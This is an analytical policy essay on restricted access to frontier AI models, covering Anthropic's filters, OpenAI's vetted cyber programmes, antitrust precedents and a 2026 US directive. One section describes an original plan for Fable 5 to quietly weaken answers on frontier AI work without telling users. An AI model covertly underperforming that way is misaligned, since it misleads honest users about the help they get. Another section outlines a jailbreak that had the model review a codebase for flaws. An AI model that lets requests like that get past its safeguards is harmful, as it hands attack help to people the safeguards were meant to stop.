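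It is unclear whether Anthropic would have built the distillation filter without the commercial benefit. The filter is probably justified as long as it rarely catches honest users, because anyone it catches still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic made an exception for users such as a university that wants to train a small model for medical notes and can keep it secure.

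### The hidden limits on AI research

The limits on frontier AI development caused the most controversy. They covered work such as designing AI chips or building systems to train large models. In the original version, which Stratechery quotes, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or slightly retraining the model.

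Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, a technical report of more than 300 pages. Its launch announcement describes the filters for the other three areas but not this one. Someone who read only the announcement would have believed that Fable 5 told users whenever it switched to weaker answers.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits could still matter a great deal to those organisations. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limits would apply to at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The actual share may be lower, because companies that build AI models probably use Fable 5 more than average.

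Users who don't know about a filter are less likely to look for a way round it, which is one security advantage of hiding it. But that also applies to the filter on hacking, where the danger is more immediate, and Anthropic made that one visible. A hidden limit could also mislead honest users, such as a researcher who gets poor results and concludes that an idea doesn't work, when Anthropic has weakened the model's help.

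Anthropic reversed this part of the policy within days of the launch. Willison (2026) reports that the company apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". According to the system card, revised on 11 June, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go visibly to an Opus model. The API blocks flagged requests by default and gives the developer a reason. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction altogether would be much better.

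Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the limits that remain. Anthropic fears speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may have weaker safeguards, though the company is unsure how severe this danger is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. A heading in the system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", which may mean only that Anthropic expected the users to be competitors.

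Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. Fortune (2026) quotes his argument that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That holds only until another company catches up. That company could then use what it had learned to go further, possibly with weaker safeguards.

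Howard's objection still exposes a weakness in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in its own work before release, and the model's system card includes an example from research on steering models. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use adds to it. Anthropic could justify treating others differently only on the narrower ground that they may have worse safeguards, and a rival could answer that by showing that its safeguards are as good.

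The hidden limits were not justified, because a visible filter was available and Anthropic adopted it within days. The motive for the visible limits is unclear. They could reflect a sincere worry about careless rivals, but they also help Anthropic stay ahead, and Anthropic announced no exemption process for developers with strong safeguards.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams (Machine Herald, 2026).

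OpenAI was already restricting access when Altman made the remark, so this was not the reversal it appears to be. Its access programme was two months older than Glasswing, so OpenAI did not get the idea of vetting security users from there. Price Per Token describes the April announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber as a reaction to Mythos, which is plausible given the timing.

Anthropic had also withheld an entire model, while OpenAI had withheld only a version that refuses fewer requests. Someone could object to how much Anthropic withheld, or to how it described the danger, and still want OpenAI to vet people who ask for exploits, without contradiction.

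Altman's accusation is harder to defend. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI limited the preview to defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure". If OpenAI considered that ability dangerous enough to restrict in May, Anthropic's concern in April was probably more than marketing.

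The remark and the release are weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. A company without a comparable product gains by mocking a competitor's warning, and once it has such a product, it may gain by offering the same kind of exclusive access. The scope of a restriction and its cost to the company are better evidence.

By that standard, the limits on GPT-6 Astra look mainly like a safety measure. OpenAI delayed the model in August because of its hacking ability, which postponed income from its most capable product. It also keeps Astra's stricter safeguards on for Daybreak Blue users, even though it has already vetted them, which would be an odd choice if it mainly wanted to earn more from Astra.

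The restriction is also fairly narrow, since it covers only the use of Astra for security work. It therefore looks more like a safety measure than a way to segment the market. The factors OpenAI uses to admit users are too vague for outsiders to tell whether it selects them fairly or favours large customers.

### Four conditions in the access programmes

A restriction can be justified as a whole and still include conditions that do little for safety. Four conditions are worth judging separately, and both companies have some form of each.

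| Condition | Risk it could lower | Free or cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | Untraceable accounts; people opening many accounts | Free account with a verified identity |
| Data retention | Attacks spread over many requests; new ways round the filters | Storage under the customer's control, with automated checks |
| Business account for upper tiers | Stolen or shared logins | Any account with individual logins, limits by role and hardware keys |
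| Limits on resale | Unknown people using an approved account | Resale by approved firms that verify every customer |

#### Paid plans

Requiring payment adds little safety once a developer has checked an applicant's identity. A payment card can help trace a user, but a verified passport does so better. The price of a subscription also does not deter a criminal who expects to steal much more than that.

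The cost of computing is a better explanation. Stratechery cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that a $200 subscription covers up to $8,000 of Claude use at normal prices. Security work often means searching large amounts of code, so free accounts could quickly become expensive. A limit on free use would control this cost without excluding people who can't pay.

Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use Mythos 5.1. This rule is almost certainly about price or capacity, because from 8 July Anthropic also required credits for Fable 5 on several plans, even though it did not vet Fable's users. Anthropic should list the rule that way.

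Some defenders already have a free substitute for direct access to the models. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects for security flaws using the company's strongest models. Maintainers can learn about flaws in their projects without getting a tool that could attack other people's software. This would not help a penetration tester who has to carry out an attack.

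#### Data retention

The safety case for keeping data is stronger. An attacker can divide a break-in into many requests that each look harmless, and a filter that checks them one at a time may miss the pattern. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when the customer uses a cloud provider. The rule also covers Fable 5, so it does not distinguish approved users from everyone else.

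Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on this data. It deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and logs every time a person opens it. Stratechery suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on the data if few customers leave over the new rule, because nothing prevents the company from changing its mind and customers' real work is valuable for improving models.

That prediction has not come true, as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell. For now, the rule probably hurts the company's business, because it ended a promise of zero data retention that some businesses had relied on. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises the concern that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to the government.

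The customer-controlled storage that Anthropic is developing would address much of this. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic expects to offer it to eligible companies in autumn 2026. It should lower the risk about as well as storage by Anthropic, if customers cannot delete or alter records before the checks run. The current exemptions are hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is necessary, and would be easier to defend if Anthropic explained what other supervision the exempt organisations accept. Retention is justified on safety grounds, but Anthropic should store the data with a third party or commit by contract never to train on it.

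#### Business accounts for the upper tiers

Anthropic requires Red Team users to have an Enterprise or API account. This lowers a real risk, because a Team plan cannot limit approval to the people who do security work. The rule also looks like a way to sell expensive contracts, but the API option makes that motive less likely, because a small testing firm can pay only for what it uses.

The plan is still only a substitute for the controls that matter, which are limiting access by role and enforcing secure logins. If Anthropic gave Team customers these controls, the safety reason for excluding them would disappear. Building the features costs money, so a temporary exclusion is reasonable, but continuing it after they exist would look commercial.

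Both companies' preference for organisations has a similar weakness, since an organisation isn't necessarily more secure than an experienced individual. A closed remote workspace would deal with much of the same risk.

#### Resale

If a developer allowed resale, a criminal who could not pass an identity check might buy access from someone who had passed one. Limits on resale reduce that risk, which free accounts or lower prices would not do.

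Bans on reselling access also protect the developer's income. Charging different groups different prices works only if customers who pay less cannot resell to those who pay more. Without a ban, for example, an organisation that received free credits could sell its access to a company that would otherwise pay full price.

A complete ban goes further than safety requires. Glasswing's use of outside cloud platforms shows that a developer can provide a model through another company and still decide who gets access. A security firm could similarly verify each customer, keep logs and report misuse. Both companies already allow some of this for firms they approve separately.

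The limits are justified for anonymous resale. They are harder to defend when a firm offers to identify every user and the developer still refuses, especially if the two compete for the same customers. Such cases may become more common. Along with its scanner, Anthropic launched a programme that sends its engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks, work that security firms also sell.

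## When a safety restriction shuts out competitors

A developer can be right that a capability is dangerous and still use the danger as an excuse to refuse a competitor access. The closest precedent for restricted AI models is the case of American manufacturers of dangerous medicines, who were accused of doing the same for years until Congress changed the law in 2019.

### How drug safety programmes kept out cheaper copies

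The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some medicines only if the manufacturer runs a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). One such medicine is thalidomide, which doctors use to treat a blood cancer but which can cause severe birth defects. The strictest programmes have "elements to assure safe use", such as limits on who may prescribe or dispense the drug. In May 2018, 45 of the 74 programmes had such elements, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation.

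A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic copy of a drug must test it against samples of the original, which it can normally buy from a wholesaler. If a safety programme prevents this, the company has to ask the manufacturer, which will lose sales if the copy reaches the market. Congressional Research Service (2017) cites testimony from the FDA's drug evaluation centre that some manufacturers used the programmes to delay or refuse the sale of samples. Others argued that the programmes are rare and that the FDA restricts distribution only when a drug would otherwise be too dangerous to approve.

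A company that restricts access to its drug and a generic competitor that wants to test it could both be right. The drug may need strict controls to protect patients, while a generic company that takes the same precautions can test it safely.

Some manufacturers restricted distribution even when the FDA did not require it. Pink Sheet (2015), a trade publication, named Acorda Therapeutics and Actelion among them. Most restrictions on AI models are similar, because developers design the restrictions themselves.

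At first the FDA had little power to stop the refusals. Pink Sheet's *Generic Companies Gain Little From FDA Decision On Access To REMS Drugs* (2013) reports that the FDA concluded the law did not let it add a ban on blocking generic rivals to a safety programme. It could only review a generic company's precautions and, if they were comparable to the manufacturer's, send the manufacturer a letter saying that the programme did not prevent it from selling to that company. The FDA had sent 21 of these letters when it began publishing the complaints it received.

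The letters addressed the safety objection but did not require anyone to sell. In interviews with the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, officials from three of the five original manufacturers said the letters addressed their safety concerns. Three of the four generic companies said the letters were not useful because a manufacturer could ignore them.

The published list of complaints covered 52 drugs. Celgene, which sold thalidomide as Thalomid and a related cancer drug as Revlimid, was the subject of 31 inquiries and Actelion of 26, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Just under half of the drugs had a safety programme that limited distribution, so manufacturers had no such programme to cite for the rest. This suggests that safety was often not the main reason for a refusal. The list is only moderate evidence because, as RAPS notes,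 the FDA had not independently investigated the complaints.

### The Celgene cases

The generic manufacturer Mylan sued Celgene in 2014 for refusing to sell it samples of Thalomid and Revlimid. Celgene defended its refusals partly on safety grounds. The Federal Trade Commission argued in a brief that refusing to sell to a potential rival can break competition law in some circumstances. A federal court in New Jersey allowed much of the case to proceed, but the companies settled in 2019, so no trial determined whether the safety reason was genuine. Patients also brought a class action, claiming that Celgene's delays had forced them to pay higher prices.

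According to RAPS, the FTC had not brought its own case over samples by the time of the GAO's report. In 2020 it brought one against Vyera Pharmaceuticals, which had restricted distribution of the anti-parasite drug Daraprim even though the drug had no FDA safety programme. A federal court in New York ruled against the company's scheme in 2022.

Mylan's case took about five years. A ruling that late can still help a generic drug company, because a drug may sell for decades, but a security firm that had to wait five years for access to an AI model would get an obsolete one.

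### What the CREATES Act changed

The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, lets a generic drug company sue a manufacturer that refuses to sell it samples on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms". According to the FDA, if the generic company wins, the court orders the sale, awards legal costs, and may impose a financial penalty. The generic company does not have to prove that the manufacturer has a monopoly or wanted to exclude it.

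For a drug with a restrictive safety programme, the process has three steps:

1. The generic company asks the FDA for a Covered Product Authorization, which confirms that its precautions are good enough. The FDA must act within 120 days.
2. The company sends the authorisation to the manufacturer with its request for samples. The manufacturer has 31 days to deliver them.
3. If the manufacturer does not deliver, the company can sue. It must prove that it has the authorisation and that the manufacturer did not supply enough samples on fair terms.

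The law firm Covington (2020) sets out these deadlines. The statute also protects a manufacturer from liability if the generic company fails to follow adequate safeguards. Without that protection, a manufacturer might reasonably fear having to pay for a rival's accident.

When Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reported on the programme, the FDA had issued 60 authorisations for generic drugmakers to obtain samples of tightly controlled brand-name drugs and had denied only two, so the regulator usually found a safe way for a rival to handle these drugs. Some earlier refusals to supply samples may still have been justified, because companies with poor precautions may not have applied.

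The act works because a regulator that gains nothing from the sale decides whether the rival can handle the product safely, so the manufacturer can no longer decide this in its own favour. The court only has to check whether the manufacturer delivered the product.

### Using a neutral certificate for AI access

A neutral body could similarly certify that a competitor's security team meets the conditions for access to a restricted AI model. It would check logins, devices, staff and the separation between the security team and the people who train models. A developer that published such conditions would have to accept the certificate as proof or explain which risk the certificate does not cover. Anthropic already accepts some evidence from outsiders, such as testing accreditations, but it still decides for itself whether an applicant is safe.

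The timetable would have to be much shorter than the one in the CREATES Act, under which a generic company may have to wait 151 days, or about five months, before it can sue. Open-weight models may catch up in about that time, so a certificate that took five months for each model would often arrive when the applicant no longer needed it. The certifying body should therefore assess each organisation once and let the certificate cover several models and developers, with a quick additional check when a new model is much more dangerous.

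The rest of the act is harder to apply to AI models. Congress wanted generic companies to copy medicines, and gave them access to samples so that they could. But copying a restricted AI model through distillation is itself a danger, so a certificate would have to cover what the rival does with the outputs as well as how it protects its account.

Quantity also matters more for AI than for drugs, because a rival that could set its own usage limit might collect enough of a model's answers to train a competing one. An earlier U.S. House version of the bill let the generic company determine how many samples it needed for testing. For AI, the certifying body should set the limit.

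### What a complainant must show first

No law like the CREATES Act covers AI models, so a rival denied access would have to rely on general competition law, which treats a decision by one company differently from an agreement between several. If a developer refuses access on its own, a complainant in the United States must normally show that the developer has monopoly power and used it to exclude competition, or that it came dangerously close to gaining a monopoly. In the European Union, the developer must have a dominant position, meaning enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors and customers.

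Whether a company has market power depends on which products count as part of its market. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, argued in a European case that nail guns, cartridges and nails formed one market, according to a report of its appeal on Lexploria. The European Commission treated them as three, and Hilti was dominant in each. A complainant against an AI developer would similarly want a narrow market, such as models that can write working exploits, while the developer would want the market to include all general-purpose models.

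Even in the narrow market, dominance would have been hard to prove in 2026. The judges in Hilti's case treated market shares of 70% and 80% as strong evidence of dominance. Anthropic may have had the only model of its class in early April, but OpenAI had a comparable one within weeks. A lead of a few months is weak evidence of lasting market power. The evidence would be stronger if one developer stayed ahead for years and customers could not switch.

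### The limited duty to deal in the United States

American law seldom forces a company to help a competitor. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. A telecommunications law required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to let rivals use its network. Regulators penalised Verizon for handling rivals' orders badly. Trinko, a law firm that bought telephone service from one of those rivals, then sued Verizon under competition law.

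The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from investing and would require judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly. The Court also reasoned that forced sharing can bring competitors into negotiations where they might collude. Verizon already had a duty to share under telecommunications law, and the Court declined to add a second duty under competition law.

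*Trinko* kept a narrow exception from an earlier case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The Court inferred that the company was giving up income to harm a competitor.

An AI developer that refuses access to a rival it has never supplied is probably safe under American antitrust law, even if its safety reason is weak. The risk is greater if the developer has served a security firm profitably for years, then launches its own security service and cuts the firm off while still serving similar customers. A documented safety reason would help, because it would offer an explanation for giving up that income other than excluding a rival. In *Trinko*, the Court also gave weight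 to the regulators who already supervised Verizon. No comparable regulator supervises access to AI models, so that part of the Court's reasoning protects a developer less.

### Hilti and the safety of a rival's product

European law requires more of a dominant company. Two British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted Hilti's nail guns. The guns also needed cartridge strips, which Hilti had patented. Eurofix and Bauco complained that Hilti would not supply the strips without its own nails, cut discounts for customers who bought other nails, and persuaded a Dutch distributor to stop supplying the two firms. Hilti argued that the rival nails were dangerous or of poor quality.

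The European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro) in 1987, and the Court of First Instance upheld the decision in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). The court held that the alleged danger did not justify Hilti's conduct, because Hilti could have used national laws on product liability and misleading advertising instead. A dominant company may report a dangerous product, but it may not itself drive the product from the market to protect its commercial position.

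Hilti's earlier behaviour also made its safety reason hard to believe. According to *Eurofix-Bauco v. Hilti*, Quimbee's summary for law students, Hilti had not warned customers about the nails, written to its rivals about the danger or told any regulator. A company that feared injuries would probably have done at least one of these things.

A milder solution was available for cartridge strips. The licences that rivals obtained to make them required reasonable precautions to keep the strips safe. The head of the British patent office had decided that such a clause was justified (European Commission, 1987). As under the CREATES Act, a public official dealt with the danger while the rivals stayed in business.

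*Hilti* applies most directly when a dominant AI developer refuses a competitor access because the competitor's own models have weak safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for limiting Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, although nobody has shown that Anthropic is dominant. The judgment is less relevant when a developer fears that a careless customer will let the developer's model leak, because that danger comes from the developer's own product, which it has a much better claim to control.

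The reasoning also depended on Hilti being able to turn to public authorities and courts. There may be no regulator with the power to act on a developer's warning about a rival's unsafe model. This weakens the analogy, but before refusing access, the developer can still tell the rival what is wrong and report the danger, which Hilti failed to do.

### Android Auto and security as a reason to refuse

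The European Union's highest court considered a refusal on security grounds in 2025. In September 2018, the Italian company Enel X had asked Google to make its app JuicePass work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. JuicePass lets drivers find and book charging stations. Google refused, at first saying that it had templates (standard designs that developers adapt) only for media and messaging apps. When Enel X asked again in December, Google cited security and the cost of building a new template, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

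Enel X complained about Google to the Italian competition authority in February 2019. Google published a template in October 2020, and the authority later fined it more than €102 million. Google appealed, and an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) holds that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform that it built for other companies to use, even if they could stay in business without it. It is enough that access would make the other companies' products more attractive and that the refusal could harm competition. An older, stricter test, which requires that access be indispensable, still applies to facilities that a company built only for itself.

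Google could justify its refusal if no template existed and creating one was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it had to build a template within a reasonable time, and it could charge an appropriate price. In October 2025 the Italian court found no real justification for the refusal, according to Conventus Law. The court upheld the main decision but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine.

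A hosted AI model that outside companies pay to use looks like a platform built for others. If it counts as one, a dominant developer could not reject a security firm for long merely because the developer had no procedure for vetting such firms. It would have to create one, unless no procedure could make access safe. A model that a developer uses only for its own research would probably fall under the older test.

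The fit is imperfect because the court discussed danger to the platform itself, while an exploit written by an AI model mainly endangers other people's computers. A court would probably accept that danger as a legitimate concern too, but no court has yet said how serious or well documented it must be. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) also questions whether a refusal should be unlawful just because access would make an app more attractive.

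### Security firms and rival AI developers

A security firm would usually have a stronger case than a rival AI developer. If the restricted model's developer also sells security services, it can use its control of the model to win customers from the firm, much as Google's map service competed with JuicePass. A rival developer can test its systems with its own models, and it has more opportunity to distil the restricted one. Its best argument would be that the model's developer gives access to other companies that pose the same risk.

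A dominant developer should record its safety reason when it refuses a competitor, and keep to it. Google changed its explanation within three months, and Hilti had never reported the danger it later described. If the competitor meets the conditions in a written refusal and the developer then adds new ones, a judge will have good reason to doubt the original explanation.

A high price can have the same effect as a refusal. In February 2026, the European Commission charged Meta with shutting rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. Meta then offered access for a fee, and the Commission issued further charges in April because it considered the fee equivalent to the earlier ban, according to Quartz (2026). The Commission has not yet made a final decision, but a developer that offers a competitor access at a price nobody could pay might face the same objection.

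As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no public competition complaint about access to a restricted AI model, though someone may have complained to a regulator confidentially. The main American lawsuit against AI developers concerns an alleged agreement to slow development.

### When developers agree on common criteria

Shared access criteria would spare applicants from proving the same facts to every developer. They would also create a legal risk that a developer acting alone does not face, because an agreement between competitors can be illegal under American law even if none of them has a monopoly.

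The Supreme Court considered a safety defence for such an agreement in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public.

The Court held the rule unlawful. Companies could not defend an agreement to suppress competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court did not forbid all professional standards, accepting that some can help a market work. Governments also remained free to regulate the safety of buildings.

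A common standard for checking identity documents seems fairly safe under this judgment, because developers would still compete on price, speed and the quality of their models. An agreement not to sell exploit-writing tools to small firms, or to charge a minimum price, would be much closer to the engineers' rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes a competition expert who thinks the 1978 judgment arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Most of the experts it consulted opposed a special exemption for AI safety but wanted guidance from the competition authorities.

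Existing guidance covers part of the problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts this with information about prices, output, customers and strategy, which competitors should not share with each other. Sharing release dates or the terms on which developers offer their models carries more antitrust risk than sharing technical threat information.

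A shared list of refused applicants would contain both types of information, since it would identify possible attackers and also reveal who wanted to buy what. It would also change how errors affect people. Take the earlier illustrative check, which wrongly refuses 5% of 9,900 legitimate applicants and admits 10% of 100 malicious ones. Suppose everyone applies to three developers, whose errors are independent:

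| | Three separate decisions | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants refused by all three | About 1 | 495 |
| Malicious applicants admitted by at least one | About 27 | 10 |

Sharing decisions would keep out 17 more attackers but exclude almost 500 more honest applicants from every model. Real developers ask for similar documents, so their errors would overlap and both differences would be smaller. A better compromise would be for developers to share facts they have confirmed, such as a forged certificate or a stolen account, and make their own decisions. Applicants should be able to see and correct their shared records.

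### Project Glasswing and the lawsuit over slowing down

In an opinion piece for the competition policy site ProMarket, Singh argues that Project Glasswing could be an unlawful agreement. Google, for example, could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser before smaller rivals had the same chance. The members also shared information and best practices with one another.

Members do get a head start, but that does not show that they agreed to exclude anyone. Anthropic appears to have chosen the participants, and one supplier's choice is easier to defend than a joint boycott. The argument that members agreed to exclude competitors would be much stronger if they had asked Anthropic to keep a particular one out. Information sharing is a separate risk, which members can reduce by sharing only information about flaws and repairs.

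Singh suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department could examine how long the exclusivity lasts, whether members use the model to improve their commercial products, and whether the restriction is broader than security requires. It issued several of these letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's competition work, said in September that no leading AI developer had yet requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

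The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the authorities are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. They seem unlikely to support a broad exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that AI companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

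Guidance would not prevent private lawsuits. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. This resembles the engineers' case, where a sincere concern would not have saved the agreement. The suit was still pending on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

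Developers that want common access criteria could lower the risk of shutting out competitors by having an independent standards body write them. The body should include small developers, security firms and applicants, and it should publish the evidence for each condition. Each developer should remain free to adopt or reject the standard, set its own prices and admit applicants who prove the same facts in another way. If a small developer can't afford the required checks, the body should offer a cheaper method that reduces the safety risk equally well, because a standard that only the largest companies can meet would exclude their competitors even if nobody intended it to.

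## When a government chooses the users

A government office has no sales to protect, so in principle it could choose a model's users without the developer's conflict of interest. In June 2026 the US government began influencing who could use the strongest American models, first through an export control and then through requests that developers accepted. It has published the executive order behind the process, but almost nothing about how it picks users.

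### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has enough hacking ability to be a "covered frontier model".

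Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then select these partners together, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model before everyone else. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

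This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an organisation that officials leave out cannot rely on it in court.

The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer looking for large contracts would probably overlook many of these organisations.

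### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Its account comes from another company's lawsuit against the government and an article on the legal site Lawfare. Protect Democracy also says the department had never before used export controls to decide who could use a model.

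CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An employer applying the older deemed-export rules may have only a few engineers' papers to check, but Anthropic had one evening to comply for a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

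In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need access controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep Mythos 5 running for some American teams, but they would also require collecting citizenship records from many people who pose no risk.

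### What the jailbreak showed

The government's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Amazon had warned the government that users could get around the model's safeguards.

Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, already known flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, can do the same without a jailbreak.

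Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, came to a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he and Anthropic are right, the demonstrated jailbreak added almost no risk, and suspending the models did little to protect anyone from it.

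That conclusion depends on how far the demonstration generalises. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so the same request might have exposed more serious flaws in other code. A fair test would compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with the best public models on the same difficult codebases. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such a test.

Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought the original safeguards were strong, which makes an emergency shutdown harder to justify.

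The directive was also poorly targeted at the risk from the jailbreak. Approved users of Mythos 5 could already use it with some filters off, so bypassing Fable's filters gave them little new. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Barring foreign nationals would make more sense if the government was mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, but it did not say so publicly.

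The industry has no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak is, so there was no agreed way to settle the argument. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are working on one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Until they finish, officials can treat any jailbreak as an emergency, and developers can dismiss it as narrow.

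### The limited return of Mythos 5 and the release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Around 100 reportedly got access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Glasswing's international members had to wait while Anthropic negotiated for them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

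Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but offered it to only about 20 customers, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about these customers' participation. The Next Web (2026) reports Bloomberg's stronger claim that the government approved the customers one by one.

OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It agreed to the limit but objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, partners abroad and others. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but that would have carried an obvious risk, because two weeks earlier a government directive had taken a rival's newest models offline.

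### The unpublished framework

In June, officials were choosing users before they had finished the framework for doing so. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. An unnamed official said that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted by Protect Democracy).

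On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies. The participants who can see it include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop*. A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

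The framework does not cover open models, so a company planning to publish its model's weights does not face the review required of a company that keeps control of an equally capable model. Restrictions imposed after release would come too late, which is a reason to review a dangerous open model beforehand.

Protect Democracy sued for the framework on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. The government's index of these records, as described by a small news site in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes:

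- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

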